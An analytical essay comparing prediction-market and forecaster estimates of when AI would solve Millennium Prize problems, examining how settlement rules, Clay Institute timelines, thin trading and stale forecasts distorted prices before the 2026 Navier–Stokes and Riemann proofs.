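In July 2025, Manifold had three very similar markets on when AI would solve a Millennium problem. Two of them, a yes-or-no market and one that divided the years up to 2050 into five periods, put the chance before 2030 at 31%. The third, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put it at 55%.

The rules don't explain the difference. The yes-or-no market and the one at 55% have nearly the same rules. Both require a peer-reviewed paper or a submission accepted by the Clay Institute, and both forbid people from contributing new mathematical insights. If anything, the rules of the market at 55% are stricter, because they don't list prompting among the things people may do.

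The way the markets divided up the years may have affected their forecasts. The market at 55% offered 2030–2049 as a single option, which stood at 35%. The other market on the year split almost the same two decades into four options, which together stood at about 70%. This is consistent with partition dependence, in which people give a period more probability when it is divided into more options. But the market at 55% had only 46 traders and a volume of 2,400 mana, compared with 173 traders and 66,000 mana in the yes-or-no market, so one enthusiastic trader could easily have produced the same gap.

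In principle, someone could have bought Yes at 31 mana in one market and No at 45 in the other, and collected 100 whatever happened. This would have earned 32% by the start of 2030, or about 6% a year, and less after each purchase had moved the price. The market on the year runs until 2100, so the trader might also have needed to sell the No position to get the mana out. That is a poor return for a play currency when markets on next week's football offer a quicker one. The 31% is more trustworthy than the 55% because more people had traded on it. Two markets agreed on 31%, but this is weak support because the same traders may have set both prices.

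The market on 129 conjectures shows the same neglect within a single deadline ladder:

| Deadline | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 17% | 3% |
| Before 2027 | 18% | 13% |
| Before 2028 | 25% | 23% |
| Before 2032 | 74% | 65% |
| Before 2033 | 74% | 63% |
| Before 2039 | 75% | 75% |
| Before 2040 | 91% | 91% |

Taken literally, October's prices implied a 17% chance that AI would prove a major conjecture in the last weeks of 2025, but barely a 1% chance for the whole of 2026. By December, traders had corrected the 2025 price, and the implied chance of a proof in 2026 if none came in 2025 was a more sensible 10%. But the price was now 65% for a proof before 2032 and 63% for one before 2033, which is impossible for real probabilities because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The prices for the 2039 and 2040 deadlines imply a 64% chance of a proof in 2039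 if none has come before, and they hadn't changed in two months, probably because nobody was looking at them.

By June 2026, the market price for a proof before 2027 had risen from 13% to 21%, and 31 people were taking part. This was one of the few forecasts to move clearly in the right direction during the first half of the year. For a collaboration to count, an AI must do more than 90% of the work.

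Manifold's market on the Riemann hypothesis was even thinner. Over the winter of 2025–26, traders put the chance of no proof by 2028 at between 75% and 86%. They gave a collaboration between people and AI 8% to 20%, and an AI on its own about 3%. Traders did well to rank collaboration above AI alone, since Alpöge and Claude worked together. But these odds came from very small bets by about 20 people, with a total volume below 400 mana, less than half of what Manifold gives one new user.

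### Low forecasts that were right

Low prices proved correct in several markets with nearer deadlines, so people did not always underestimate AI on these problems. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance in late 2024 and 0.8% in January 2025, and no AI solved one of the problems by the deadline.

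Manifold traders gave 8% to nearly the same question in January 2025, ten times as much as Metaculus. The time value of money can't explain such a gap, because buying No at 92 mana offered a gain of almost 9% within six months if the true chance was as low as Metaculus implied. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had only 40 traders at the time, and its careless description lists "the Diophantine Equation" as one of the six open problems and omits P versus NP. The price later fell to 1%, and the market resolved No on 1 July.

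The tenfold gap barely affects the scores, because both forecasts get Brier scores below 0.01 if the event doesn't happen. These questions are therefore good evidence that forecasters could recognise a remote possibility, but we can't use them to tell whether 1% or 8% was the better estimate.

Metaculus' low number can also be reconciled with its higher ones. A 0.8% chance over less than six months is under 2% a year, or about 8% over five years at a constant rate. In the same month, the small group forecasting AI working alone gave 39% before 2030. To believe both numbers, a forecaster had to expect the yearly chance to rise to an average of about 10% after June 2025. That was a reasonable view of a fast-improving technology, and events have since supported it, even though the forecast of failure in the first few months was also correct.

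Manifold traders were also right about the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, giving AI a 1% chance of writing out a proof by the end of that year. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had 178 traders and a volume of 190,000 mana. The yes-or-no market with a 2030 deadline had attracted about as many traders by July 2025 but roughly a third of the volume. People seem to have traded most when they would soon get their mana back, which was also when the question was easiest to answer.

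Some low prices were right because the question was about one company. In March 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. A proof came before 2027, but from a mathematician at Anthropic. A trader who believed AI would very probably prove the hypothesis in 2026 could still have bet against OpenAI, but 3% was so low that most traders presumably expected no proof from anyone.

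On Navier–Stokes, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was nearly right about the date but wrong about the laboratory. In January 2025, he expected a solution within a year to a year and a half, according to the description of Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* OpenAI's proof came about two months after that period ended. In December 2025, traders gave DeepMind and its collaborators a 22% chance of publishing a solution in time. Hassabis's forecast was much closer than the median expert's, but he had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and the leaders of AI companies have made many predictions, so one near hit doesn't establish a good record.

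### Kalshi's contracts on the next prize

Kalshi offered the main real-money forecast, a ladder of contracts on when the Clay Mathematics Institute will next announce a Millennium Prize. Octagon AI (2026) recorded the prices in late February 2026, and Solflare in June. The hazards in this table follow from the prices:

| Deadline | Price, February | Price, June | Period | Hazard, February | Hazard, June |
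|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 6% | 3% | Rest of 2026 | 6% | 3% |
| Before 2028 | 16% | 13% | 2027 | 11% | 10% |
| Before 2029 | 21% | 33% | 2028 | 6% | 23% |
| Before 2030 | 33% | 38% | 2029 | 15% | 7% |
| Before 2035 | 57% | 58% | 2030–2034 | 36% | 32% |

The last row covers five years, so its hazard is about 8% a year. June's prices therefore implied that, if no prize had already come, one was roughly three times as likely in 2028 as in either adjacent year or a later year.

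The delay between a proof and a prize may explain the bulge. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers an award, so a trader who expected a proof in 2026 might have bet on 2028. The bulge would then be an impressive forecast of that autumn's events. But the same trader should have considered a prize before 2028 almost impossible, since nobody had published an accepted solution by the end of 2025. The contract for that deadline still cost 13 cents. Buying No at 87 cents would have earned about 9% a year before interest, on an outcome that the institute's rules made nearly certain.

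February's prices suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the bulge comes from the price of a single contract. In February the bulge was in 2029, not 2028. Over the next four months, the contract on a prize before 2029 rose by 12 cents, while the contract with the next earlier deadline fell by three cents and the one with the next later deadline rose by five. If the contract on a prize before 2029 had cost 25 cents in June instead of 33, the hazards for 2027, 2028 and 2029 would have been 10%, 14% and 17%, with no bulge.

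Eight cents was a small amount in this market. In February, buying both Yes and No on the same deadline cost between $1.02 and $1.06, so the best offers to buy and sell were two to six cents apart. Depending on where the Yes price fell within that gap, the hazard could have been anywhere from 0% to 8% for 2028 and from 9% to 20% for 2029. A similar gap in June would have reduced the bulge but not removed it.

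Octagon AI also counted only 5,537 contracts traded by late February. Each pays at most a dollar, so the winners of all those trades could receive at most $5,537 in total, which gives a professional trader little reason to study a mathematics institute's award rules. Octagon AI publishes its own model's probabilities next to Kalshi's, but they are within half a percentage point of the midpoints between the buying and selling prices, so they add no independent evidence that the prices were right.

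Prices had swung sharply earlier in February. The contract on a prize before 2035 rose from 49 to 74 cents on 2 February and fell to 58 two days later. Between those dates, the contract on a prize before 2028 dropped from 20 to 12 cents. It later reached 40 before falling back to 16 on 10 February. Octagon AI links these moves to an essay by Stephen Wolfram and a lecture on one of the problems, neither of which offered a solution. In a market this small, a few orders from one or two people would be enough to move prices this much.

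The overall level of the prices is more believable than the differences between deadlines. A constant hazard of a little under 10% a year would give probabilities of 6%, 15%, 23%, 30% and 58% for the five deadlines. The June prices were within three percentage points of these figures for the two nearest deadlines and the most distant one, and eight to ten points above them for the other two. Traders seem to have had a rough idea that a prize within a decade was slightly more likely than not, but not much of a view on the year.

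### After the announcements

The clearest response to the Navier–Stokes proof was on Metaculus, where the median date for the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s to about 2035 between July and November 2026. Forecasters had also seen OpenAI's October manuscripts by then, so the effects of the two events can't be separated. The change in probability was modest. Under the constant-hazard method, a median in the mid-2040s implies a chance of about 4% a year, and a median in 2035 implies about 8%. Forecasters roughly doubled their estimate of the annual chance after AI had solved one Millennium problem and hundreds of other open questions.

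The response to the Riemann proof was much larger. Within about a week, the price of a real-money contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the starting price was too low but that the rise was an overreaction.

Neither proof was enough to settle Kalshi's contracts on the next Millennium Prize. A trader who bought Yes at 3 cents in June, expecting AI to solve a problem before 2027, could still lose their money even though that prediction was correct.

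## How much of a price is about the settlement rules?

Kalshi's contract on a prize before 2027 will almost certainly pay nothing, despite the two proofs, because the Clay Mathematics Institute takes years to make an award. Contracts pay according to their written rules, so the price of some contracts depends more on the rule than on the chance of a breakthrough.

### Multiplying three chances

For a contract on an AI breakthrough to pay, AI must reach the result before the deadline, the body named in the rules must recognise it before the deadline, and the result must fit the wording. The probability of a Yes is therefore

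P(Yes) = P(result) × P(recognition in time, given the result) × P(fits the wording, given both)

Imagine a five-year contract that pays if AI, working alone, proves a certain conjecture and a prize committee accepts the proof by the deadline. AI has a 60% chance of finding a proof in that time, spread evenly at 12 points a year. Refereeing takes a year and the committee then waits two more, so only a proof from the first two years can count. Those years hold 24 of the 60 points, which makes the second factor 40%. If there is also a 5 in 8 chance that AI will have worked sufficiently alone, the probability of a Yes is

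0.60 × 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.15

The contract is worth 15 cents, before any discount for the time the money is locked up. Treating that price as the probability of a proof gives an estimate that is off by a factor of four.

The gap between the contract's price and the chance of a proof can grow without anyone changing their mind about AI. If two years pass with no proof, the contract is worthless because recognition can no longer come in time. But the chance of a proof in the remaining three years is still 36/76, or 47%.

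Working backwards from a price to the chance of a proof is harder. Dividing 15% by 0.25, the product of the other two factors, recovers the 60%, but someone who doesn't know those factors and guesses 0.6 and 0.8 will get 31%. If the price is an accurate probability of a Yes, the only certainty is that the chance of a proof is at least 15%, because the contract can't pay out without one.

### The Clay Institute's timetable

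The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules date from 2018. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a solution appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute then decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If so, a committee of at least three people examines it and reports "within a reasonable time". The process therefore takes at least two years after publication, with no upper limit. The deliberations are confidential, normally for 50 years, so traders can't follow them.

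In the only precedent, Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the Clay Mathematics Institute announced his Millennium Prize in 2010, according to MathWorld. The same seven-year gap would put a prize for the 2026 proofs in 2033.

Kalshi's prices from June 2026 are hard to reconcile with the two-year rule:

| Deadline for the prize | Price, June 2026 | Latest date for publishing a solution |
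|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% | End of 2024 |
| Before 2028 | 13% | End of 2025 |
| Before 2029 | 33% | End of 2026 |
| Before 2030 | 38% | End of 2027 |
| Before 2035 | 58% | End of 2032 |

The first two publication dates had already passed without an accepted solution. The 33-cent contract would pay out only if someone got a solution through peer review within about six months. Traders may have expected the institute to change its rules, which it can do, but it seems more likely that many hadn't read them. Even someone who knew in June that AI would solve two of the problems by November should have paid almost nothing for a contract on a prize being awarded before 2027.

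The Clay Mathematics Institute has shown no sign of hurrying since. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledged that computer proof-checking was far less developed when it devised the rules, but maintained that the principles behind them remain valid.

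Nobody seriously doubts that the Riemann proof is correct, but the institute also wants mathematicians to accept it because they understand it. Williams notes that Alpöge released the Lean code instead of a traditional paper. Its 17 million lines guarantee that the proof is correct but don't explain why.

Publication may be an easier condition to meet than general acceptance. The institute can relax its requirements for a journal if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. A computer check makes that advice easy to give, but there is no similar shortcut to general acceptance.

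This also means the three factors can conflict. If AI produces more of a proof without people, the proof better fits a question about AI working alone, but mathematicians may need longer to understand it.

### Who can receive the prize

An award needs a recipient, and the prize rules make almost any person eligible but don't mention AI. OpenAI has said it won't claim the million-dollar prize for Navier–Stokes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

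The institute can also include earlier researchers in an award if a solution depends crucially on their insights. OpenAI's agents used an approach called "forcing", which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to those two because the institute can't give it to an AI. That is a stretch, since the rules describe adding earlier researchers to an award, not replacing the solver with them.

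A more serious risk for traders is that nobody gets the prize. If the institute can't decide who deserves the credit, it may make no award, and it can reconsider only two years after new information appears. A contract on the prize could lose because of a dispute over credit, even if every mathematician agreed that the problem was solved.

Markets also differ on whether a refused prize counts. Kalshi's contract still pays if the winner declines the money, as Perelman did, as long as the institute announces the award. Manifold's *For which of the Millennium Prize Problems will the Million Dollars be taken* pays only if someone takes the money.

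### How much of the work AI must do

The institute's rules don't depend on how much AI contributed, but many forecasting questions do. This table gives a judgement of whether AI's role in each proof fits the wording, leaving aside publication and recognition:

| Question | What AI must do | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI working alone | Operate "independently" | Probably fits | Probably doesn't fit |
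| Manifold, before 2030 | Produce the whole argument, with no new insights from people | Probably fits | Probably doesn't fit |
| Manifold, before 2032 | Be the "principal solver", not merely a tool | Probably fits | Arguable |
| LEAP | Solve it or "substantially assist" | Very probably fits | Very probably fits |

OpenAI's staff chose the targets, which included every open Millennium problem, but the agents then worked largely autonomously. That should count as "operating independently" on Metaculus, since somebody has to start the system. Using published ideas shouldn't disqualify the system either, because human mathematicians use them too.

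Unpublished ideas are harder to deal with. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster said he didn't know whether the company had used them. OpenAI first wrote that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months couldn't possibly have influenced the system. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough on 15 August, but only part of their project, which lasted almost a year.

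If ideas from the drafts had reached the model, it would be hard to argue that the proof satisfies Manifold's rule against people adding new mathematical insights. Whoever resolves the question may have to rely on OpenAI's word, because the company holds the relevant records.

Names on a paper aren't a reliable guide to credit either. According to Willison, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster author a paper about its result but wouldn't include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. The Manifold market with the 2032 deadline requires that AI "be credited as the principal solver", so its outcome could depend partly on whom rival companies and mathematicians agree to name as authors.

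The Riemann proof is easier to classify and counts as a collaboration. Alpöge steered the search, which began in a simpler setting, and Claude came up with a decisive idea near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Manifold market that separated proofs by people, by AI and by both together had an option for collaboration, but it still requires publication in a prestigious journal.

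LEAP's wording requires the smallest contribution from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that AI counts as having substantially assisted if five mathematicians specialising in the problem's field would agree that the part it helped with was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced that part without AI.

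The last condition is the least certain for Navier–Stokes, because sceptical specialists might think people were already close. But the pair who were closest had used AI throughout, so most panels would probably accept it.

### A proof that the equations break down

The Navier–Stokes result raises a settlement problem unrelated to AI. The Kalshi contract text relayed by Solflare first says that the market pays if the institute announces a prize for any unsolved Millennium problem. But it then requires "a positive proof as originally stated" and excludes disproofs and counterexamples, except in markets that expressly allow them.

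OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, which many people would call a counterexample to the idea that they always stay smooth. But the institute evaluates a proof in either direction under its standard procedure, so a proof of breakdown can win the full prize. The institute could announce an award while traders argued that Kalshi's contract shouldn't pay.

A Yes would be more sensible, because the original problem allows either answer and OpenAI's proof proves one of them. But the ambiguity still affects the price. If traders thought there was a 15% chance that Kalshi would reject a proof of breakdown, a contract that depended only on Navier–Stokes would be worth 15% less than the chance of a prize. The Riemann proof doesn't have this risk because it establishes the hypothesis as stated.

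### Who decides a disputed case

Differences in settlement rules had already produced very different prices for the same achievement at the 2025 Olympiad, with Manifold above 90% and Polymarket at a tenth of a cent. Neither price reflected a mistake about how well the systems had done.

It was also debatable which AI, if any, had won. The Olympiad is for school students, so an AI can't literally receive a medal. OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its answers, while the Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's. A contract that required official grading could have paid on DeepMind's result but not on OpenAI's, although their scores were equal. Forecasters who wrote only "AI wins gold" left whoever resolved the question to decide which results counted.

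The three trading sites leave contested cases to different people. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides, so traders are partly betting on how that person will interpret it. Kalshi decides itself. Its Millennium contract lists 23 organisations that can verify the outcome, from the Clay Institute to CNN, but a newspaper report that AI has solved a problem isn't enough without the institute's award. Polymarket has long sent disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, some of whom may have bet on the outcome.

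A small change in wording can turn a clear case into a dispute. Struct lists a contract, with $50,000 in volume, that would have paid if the institute had announced by the end of 2025 a prize "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved". If the same contract had run until the end of 2026, traders could now be arguing over whether the words "apparently been settled" in the institute's September statement count as such an announcement. The contract would have a real chance of resolving Yes, while one that required an award would be almost worthless.

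### Dan Mayland's forecast

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a co-author of LEAP, considered the settlement rules separately from AI's ability. He gave a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

Mayland took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had declared the problem solved. A Yes by 2027 therefore required someone to propose a solution before the end of 2025 and the institute to approve it as soon as two years had passed. He thought the chance of this was negligible and was pleased to find the two-year wait, because it let him give a forecast close to zero.

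The biggest influence on Mayland's estimate for 2030 was Demis Hassabis's prediction of a solution by about mid-2026. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis, a chief executive with something to sell, was serious. Mayland also thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI's progress than overestimating it.

The panel's median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% for the experts and 20.5% for the superforecasters, about half of Mayland's. Mayland suggested that others might not have seen Hassabis's statement, or that the prize rules had lowered their forecasts.

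The experts' forecast for 2027 counts against the second explanation. Anyone who applied the two-year rule should have given a probability near zero, as Mayland did, but the median expert gave 10%. Most of the experts who gave 10% or more were presumably forecasting a proof rather than the institute's approval.

Mayland's 40% forecast is bolder than it looks, because a Yes by the end of 2030 requires a published solution by the end of 2028. If he thought the institute had, say, an 80% chance of acting in time, his forecast implied a 50% chance that AI would contribute to a published solution within about three years of the interview. The events of 2026 support that view of AI, but the institute could still act too slowly for his 2030 forecast to resolve Yes.

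The forecasts for 2027 get opposite scores depending on which event counts. This table assumes that the institute recognises no solution by the end of 2027:

| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if the proofs count | Brier score if the institute must recognise one |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

On Mayland's reading of the rules, LEAP's question tests the experts' views less cleanly than its short wording suggests. The median expert will probably receive an excellent official score for a forecast that, for many of the panel, was poor as a prediction about AI. The panel's 20% for 2030 also does not necessarily conflict with the 27% that Metaculus forecasters gave to AI working alone. The Metaculus question is stricter about AI's role, but it requires only publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it avoids the two-year wait.

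### Reading the low prices

The clearest example of a low price with almost no information about AI is Manifold's 1% for an AI writing out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025. Under the Manifold rules, the AI could have written out a proof that a person had found, but the Clay Institute had to have accepted that proof. The institute's own rules meant that someone would have needed to publish it by the end of 2023. The right price was therefore close to zero however capable AI became in 2025, so the traders' success is not evidence that they judged AI well.

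Kalshi's 3% for a prize before 2027 is no more informative, but its 58% for a prize before 2035 is more useful. Taken at face value, it means traders thought someone would more likely than not publish an acceptable solution by the end of 2032. They may not have worked through the rules, and the contract doesn't require AI to be involved. Even so, people who quoted the 3% as a sign that AI was far from solving these problems should have looked at the 2035 contract instead.

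Forecasts that don't depend on a prize being awarded are better evidence of what people expected from AI. The Manifold market with the 2032 deadline requires journal publication but not the institute's recognition, and its 11 traders gave AI a 35% chance of being the principal solver. Settlement rules can explain even less of the 2023 survey's result, because AI researchers estimated when solving such a problem would be feasible, not when a journal or committee would approve the solution. Their median answer was still 27 years.

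## Why did forecasts move so late?

The cost of locking up money, the standard explanation for wrong prices in long-dated markets, can't explain forecasts that were too low, because it raises the price of an unlikely event. Anyone who thought an event had a 10% chance could have bought Yes at 5 cents and expected to double their money on average. Metaculus forecasters and survey respondents staked no money, and their forecasts were also too low.

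Settlement rules explain Kalshi's 3% for a prize before 2027. They don't explain why Metaculus had a median of about 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis just before the proof. Five other explanations remain, and each implies something different about the record:

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| People judged AI by the pace of human mathematicians | Forecasts barely move until AI solves a problem of the same kind |
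| Old forecasts stayed in the average | Newly made forecasts are much more optimistic |
| Too few people traded | Errors go in both directions and shrink in larger groups |
| Laboratories kept results to themselves | Forecasts fail mainly between a discovery and its announcement |
| AI improved in a sudden jump | People inside the laboratories are surprised too |

### The pace of human mathematicians

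Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the 26 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. That is about 4% a year for the whole set, or 0.6% a year for each problem. The Riemann hypothesis had gone 167 years without a proof. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, gives a 1 in 169 chance of a proof in the next year, which is also about 0.6%.

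The Metaculus median of April 2044, recorded in July 2025, implies a 3.6% chance per year, six times the historical rate. So forecasters did allow for AI, but they may have started from such a small number that even a large adjustment left their forecasts far too low.

The timing of their updates supports this explanation. Their median hardly changed while AI won Olympiad gold and began solving open problems, and moved only after the Navier–Stokes result and OpenAI's October manuscripts. Someone extrapolating from AI's abilities would have updated earlier and more steadily.

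Calendar years also measure effort poorly once a company can buy a great deal of work in a few days. According to the account Willison quotes, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. Willison estimates that their output on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

A forecaster could have started from the human record and still changed their forecast much faster. If they thought there was a 10% chance that AI was now strong enough to solve any given Millennium problem with a probability of 40% a year, and that the probability was otherwise 2% a year, they would give a particular problem a 5.8% chance of being solved in the first year.

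If AI then solves one of the problems within that year, the forecaster should raise the probability that AI is strong from 10% to 69%, because a solution was 20 times as likely if it was. The chance that a second problem is solved the following year rises to 28%, almost five times the original figure. Metaculus forecasters only doubled their estimate, from about 4% a year to about 8%.

OpenAI had solved an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so a smaller update was reasonable than in the example, which treats the two problems as equally hard. But OpenAI had also released hundreds of other results by then, and those should have raised the forecast further.

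### Forecasts that nobody updated

Mowshowitz defends Metaculus by arguing that many people enter a forecast and never return to it, which can have a large effect on the median. Suppose 100 people have equal weight, and 30 of them move their date to 2029 while the other 70 leave theirs alone. The median is then the 20th-earliest date among those 70, roughly the 29th percentile of their answers. It could easily be 2035 even though everyone who was still paying attention said 2029. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

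Staleness doesn't seem to be the main cause. If it were, people who gave a fresh answer in 2026 should have done much better. The clearest counterexample is the mathematician Terence Tao, who knows the subject about as well as anyone alive. According to Häggström, Tao suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis about a month before the Metaculus reading of 2035, apparently after OpenAI's October release. The expert panel's answers were also new when the Forecasting Research Institute collected them in 2025, and the panel's median probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2027 was 10%.

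A median of only recent forecasts would not have given much warning either. If active forecasters expected a proof around the middle of 2029, a constant hazard rate implies only a 3% chance of one in the last six weeks of 2026. Stale forecasts probably made the 2035 date several years too late, but they can't explain why recent forecasts were also late.

### Few traders and little money

A shortage of traders doesn't seem to explain why forecasts moved so late. Small markets do produce erratic prices, such as the 31% and 55% that two Manifold markets gave to almost the same event. But a shortage of traders should make some prices too high and others too low, and it should matter less in bigger groups, which it didn't. In October 2025, the 20 or so traders in Manifold's Riemann market gave a proof by 2028 a 14% chance, while the median of 65 Metaculus forecasters implied roughly 10%. The two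 largest groups, the expert panel and the researchers surveyed in 2023, were no more optimistic.

Thin trading matters more for how quickly prices correct. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026, including about $68 billion that involved parlays (bets that combine several events). The contracts on the next Millennium Prize that had traded on Kalshi by late February could pay winners at most about $5,500 in total, or about four cents for every million dollars traded on the exchange in that later quarter.

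A small market can leave a mistake uncorrected for months, but its size doesn't explain why nearly everyone made the same mistake, including people who weren't trading.

### What the laboratories knew

People inside OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the results before forecasters did, but not for long:

| Result | Date known privately | Date public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, breakthrough by Alpöge and Buckmaster | 15 August | 8 September | 24 days |
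| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's solution | 5 September | 8 September | 3 days |
| Unique Games Conjecture, OpenAI's manuscript | 23 September | 6 October | 13 days |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | 16 November | 20 November | 4 days |

The third row concerns a famous conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. None of these gaps is longer than a month, so secret proofs can't explain a low forecast made in 2025 or in July 2026.

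Secret models are a better candidate explanation. OpenAI said it began its Navier–Stokes effort partly because of a "step change in performance" in a model it had not released. Outsiders could judge only the released models. If those were, say, six months behind, outsiders' forecasts should have been about six months late. A delay of that length doesn't explain a forecast of 2035 instead of 2026 unless the progress in those months was extraordinary.

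Much of the evidence was also public by October. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, as one of the biggest days in mathematical history. He counts 372 major results in the release, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Forecasters had six weeks to absorb this before the Riemann proof. One good excuse is that almost nobody understood the new proofs yet. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI's help. It must have been hard to tell from such papers how far the method would go.

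Rumours were the other public or half-public source of information, and one prompted OpenAI to attempt the Millennium problems. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw is now enough for someone else's agents to find it. A forecaster who heard that a proof existed therefore had good reason to raise their estimate sharply, because the rumour might be true and because it would prompt rivals to look for a proof.

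Kalshi's rules limit how much inside information can reach a price. According to the contract text on Solflare, nobody who holds "material, non-public information" may trade on the next Millennium Prize. Nor may employees of the organisations that verify the outcome, which include the Clay Mathematics Institute and several newspapers but no AI company. An Anthropic employee could therefore bet, but not if they had seen the Riemann proof on 16 November. It is less clear whether a rumour overheard at a conference counts as material, non-public information.

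An insider who broke the rule would have made little money. Someone who knew in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had been solved could have gained nothing from the contract on a prize before 2027, because the institute's waiting period made an award by then almost impossible. Contracts with later deadlines could have been profitable, but very few people were available to take the other side of the trade.

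*Prediction Markets Redux* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes the trade-off in such rules. Insiders make a price more accurate in the short run. But if other traders fear losing to insiders, they leave, and the price reflects less information. The post mentions a US soldier who made $400,000 on Polymarket using classified knowledge of a coming raid in Venezuela.

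Traders who fear insiders can move a price even if no insiders are trading. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a proof has a 20% chance, but suspects that one buyer in five already knows it exists. Selling to a random buyer then has a 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36% chance of losing, so the sceptic should ask for at least 36 cents for a $1 contract. This pushes prices up, so secrecy is an even less convincing explanation for prices that were too low.

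### A jump that nobody could date

The people closest to the work also seem to have been surprised. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes being left "in awe" by Claude near the end and says the proof needed far more mathematics than Alpöge had imagined as a student. The letter's timeline of the work begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, 41 days later, so in September even Alpöge could hardly have predicted the month of the proof.

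OpenAI also seems not to have known in advance which problems its model could solve. It set its agents on every open Millennium problem at once, although it could have saved a lot of computing by working only on the solvable ones, and it announced a solution to only one. Eleven weeks later, a competitor's model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

An alternative explanation is that AI didn't suddenly improve and the problem was easier than people had thought. Häggström calls this suggestion "mostly cope" and quotes a reply by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who concedes the point but adds that finding better AI algorithms may also be easier than expected. For judging forecasters, the more relevant objection is that the explanation would have to hold for many problems. One famous problem may have had an easy solution that people missed for a century, but it is much less plausible that Navier–Stokes,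 the Unique Games Conjecture and hundreds of others all did, and that AI found those solutions within three months.

The jump explains why no forecaster picked November 2026, but it only partly justifies the low probabilities. Forecasters can allow for jumps even if they can't predict when they will happen. If a major new method arrives every two years on average, and each has a one-in-four chance of being enough to solve a Millennium problem, the chance of a solution is about 12% a year. The expert panel's 10% by 2027 is close to that, so it may have been a sensible forecast of an event that happened to come early. The Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis is harder to defend, because it stayed in the 2040s through a year of visible progress and then moved too little.

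Starting from the human record therefore seems to be the most important reason forecasts were so low, and the jump in AI's results seems to be the main reason forecasters were surprised. Both can be true, since a forecaster who starts from the human record will find every jump more surprising than one who starts from AI's recent results.

### The opposite error on P versus NP

Some traders moved fast after the Riemann proof. Kalshi's contract on an answer to P versus NP before 2028 stood at about 5%. By 25 November it had passed 50%, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz reproduces. P versus NP is the Millennium problem that asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.

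The 5% is an example of slow updating. In October, first OpenAI and then Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the belief that P and NP differ. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams responded that the field should take the possibility that P = NP slightly more seriously. Most researchers still think P and NP differ. But the refutation of such a closely related hypothesis was a sign that AI could now do serious work in this field, and the price was still only 5% a month later.

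On 23 November, the same week as the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered the problem a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

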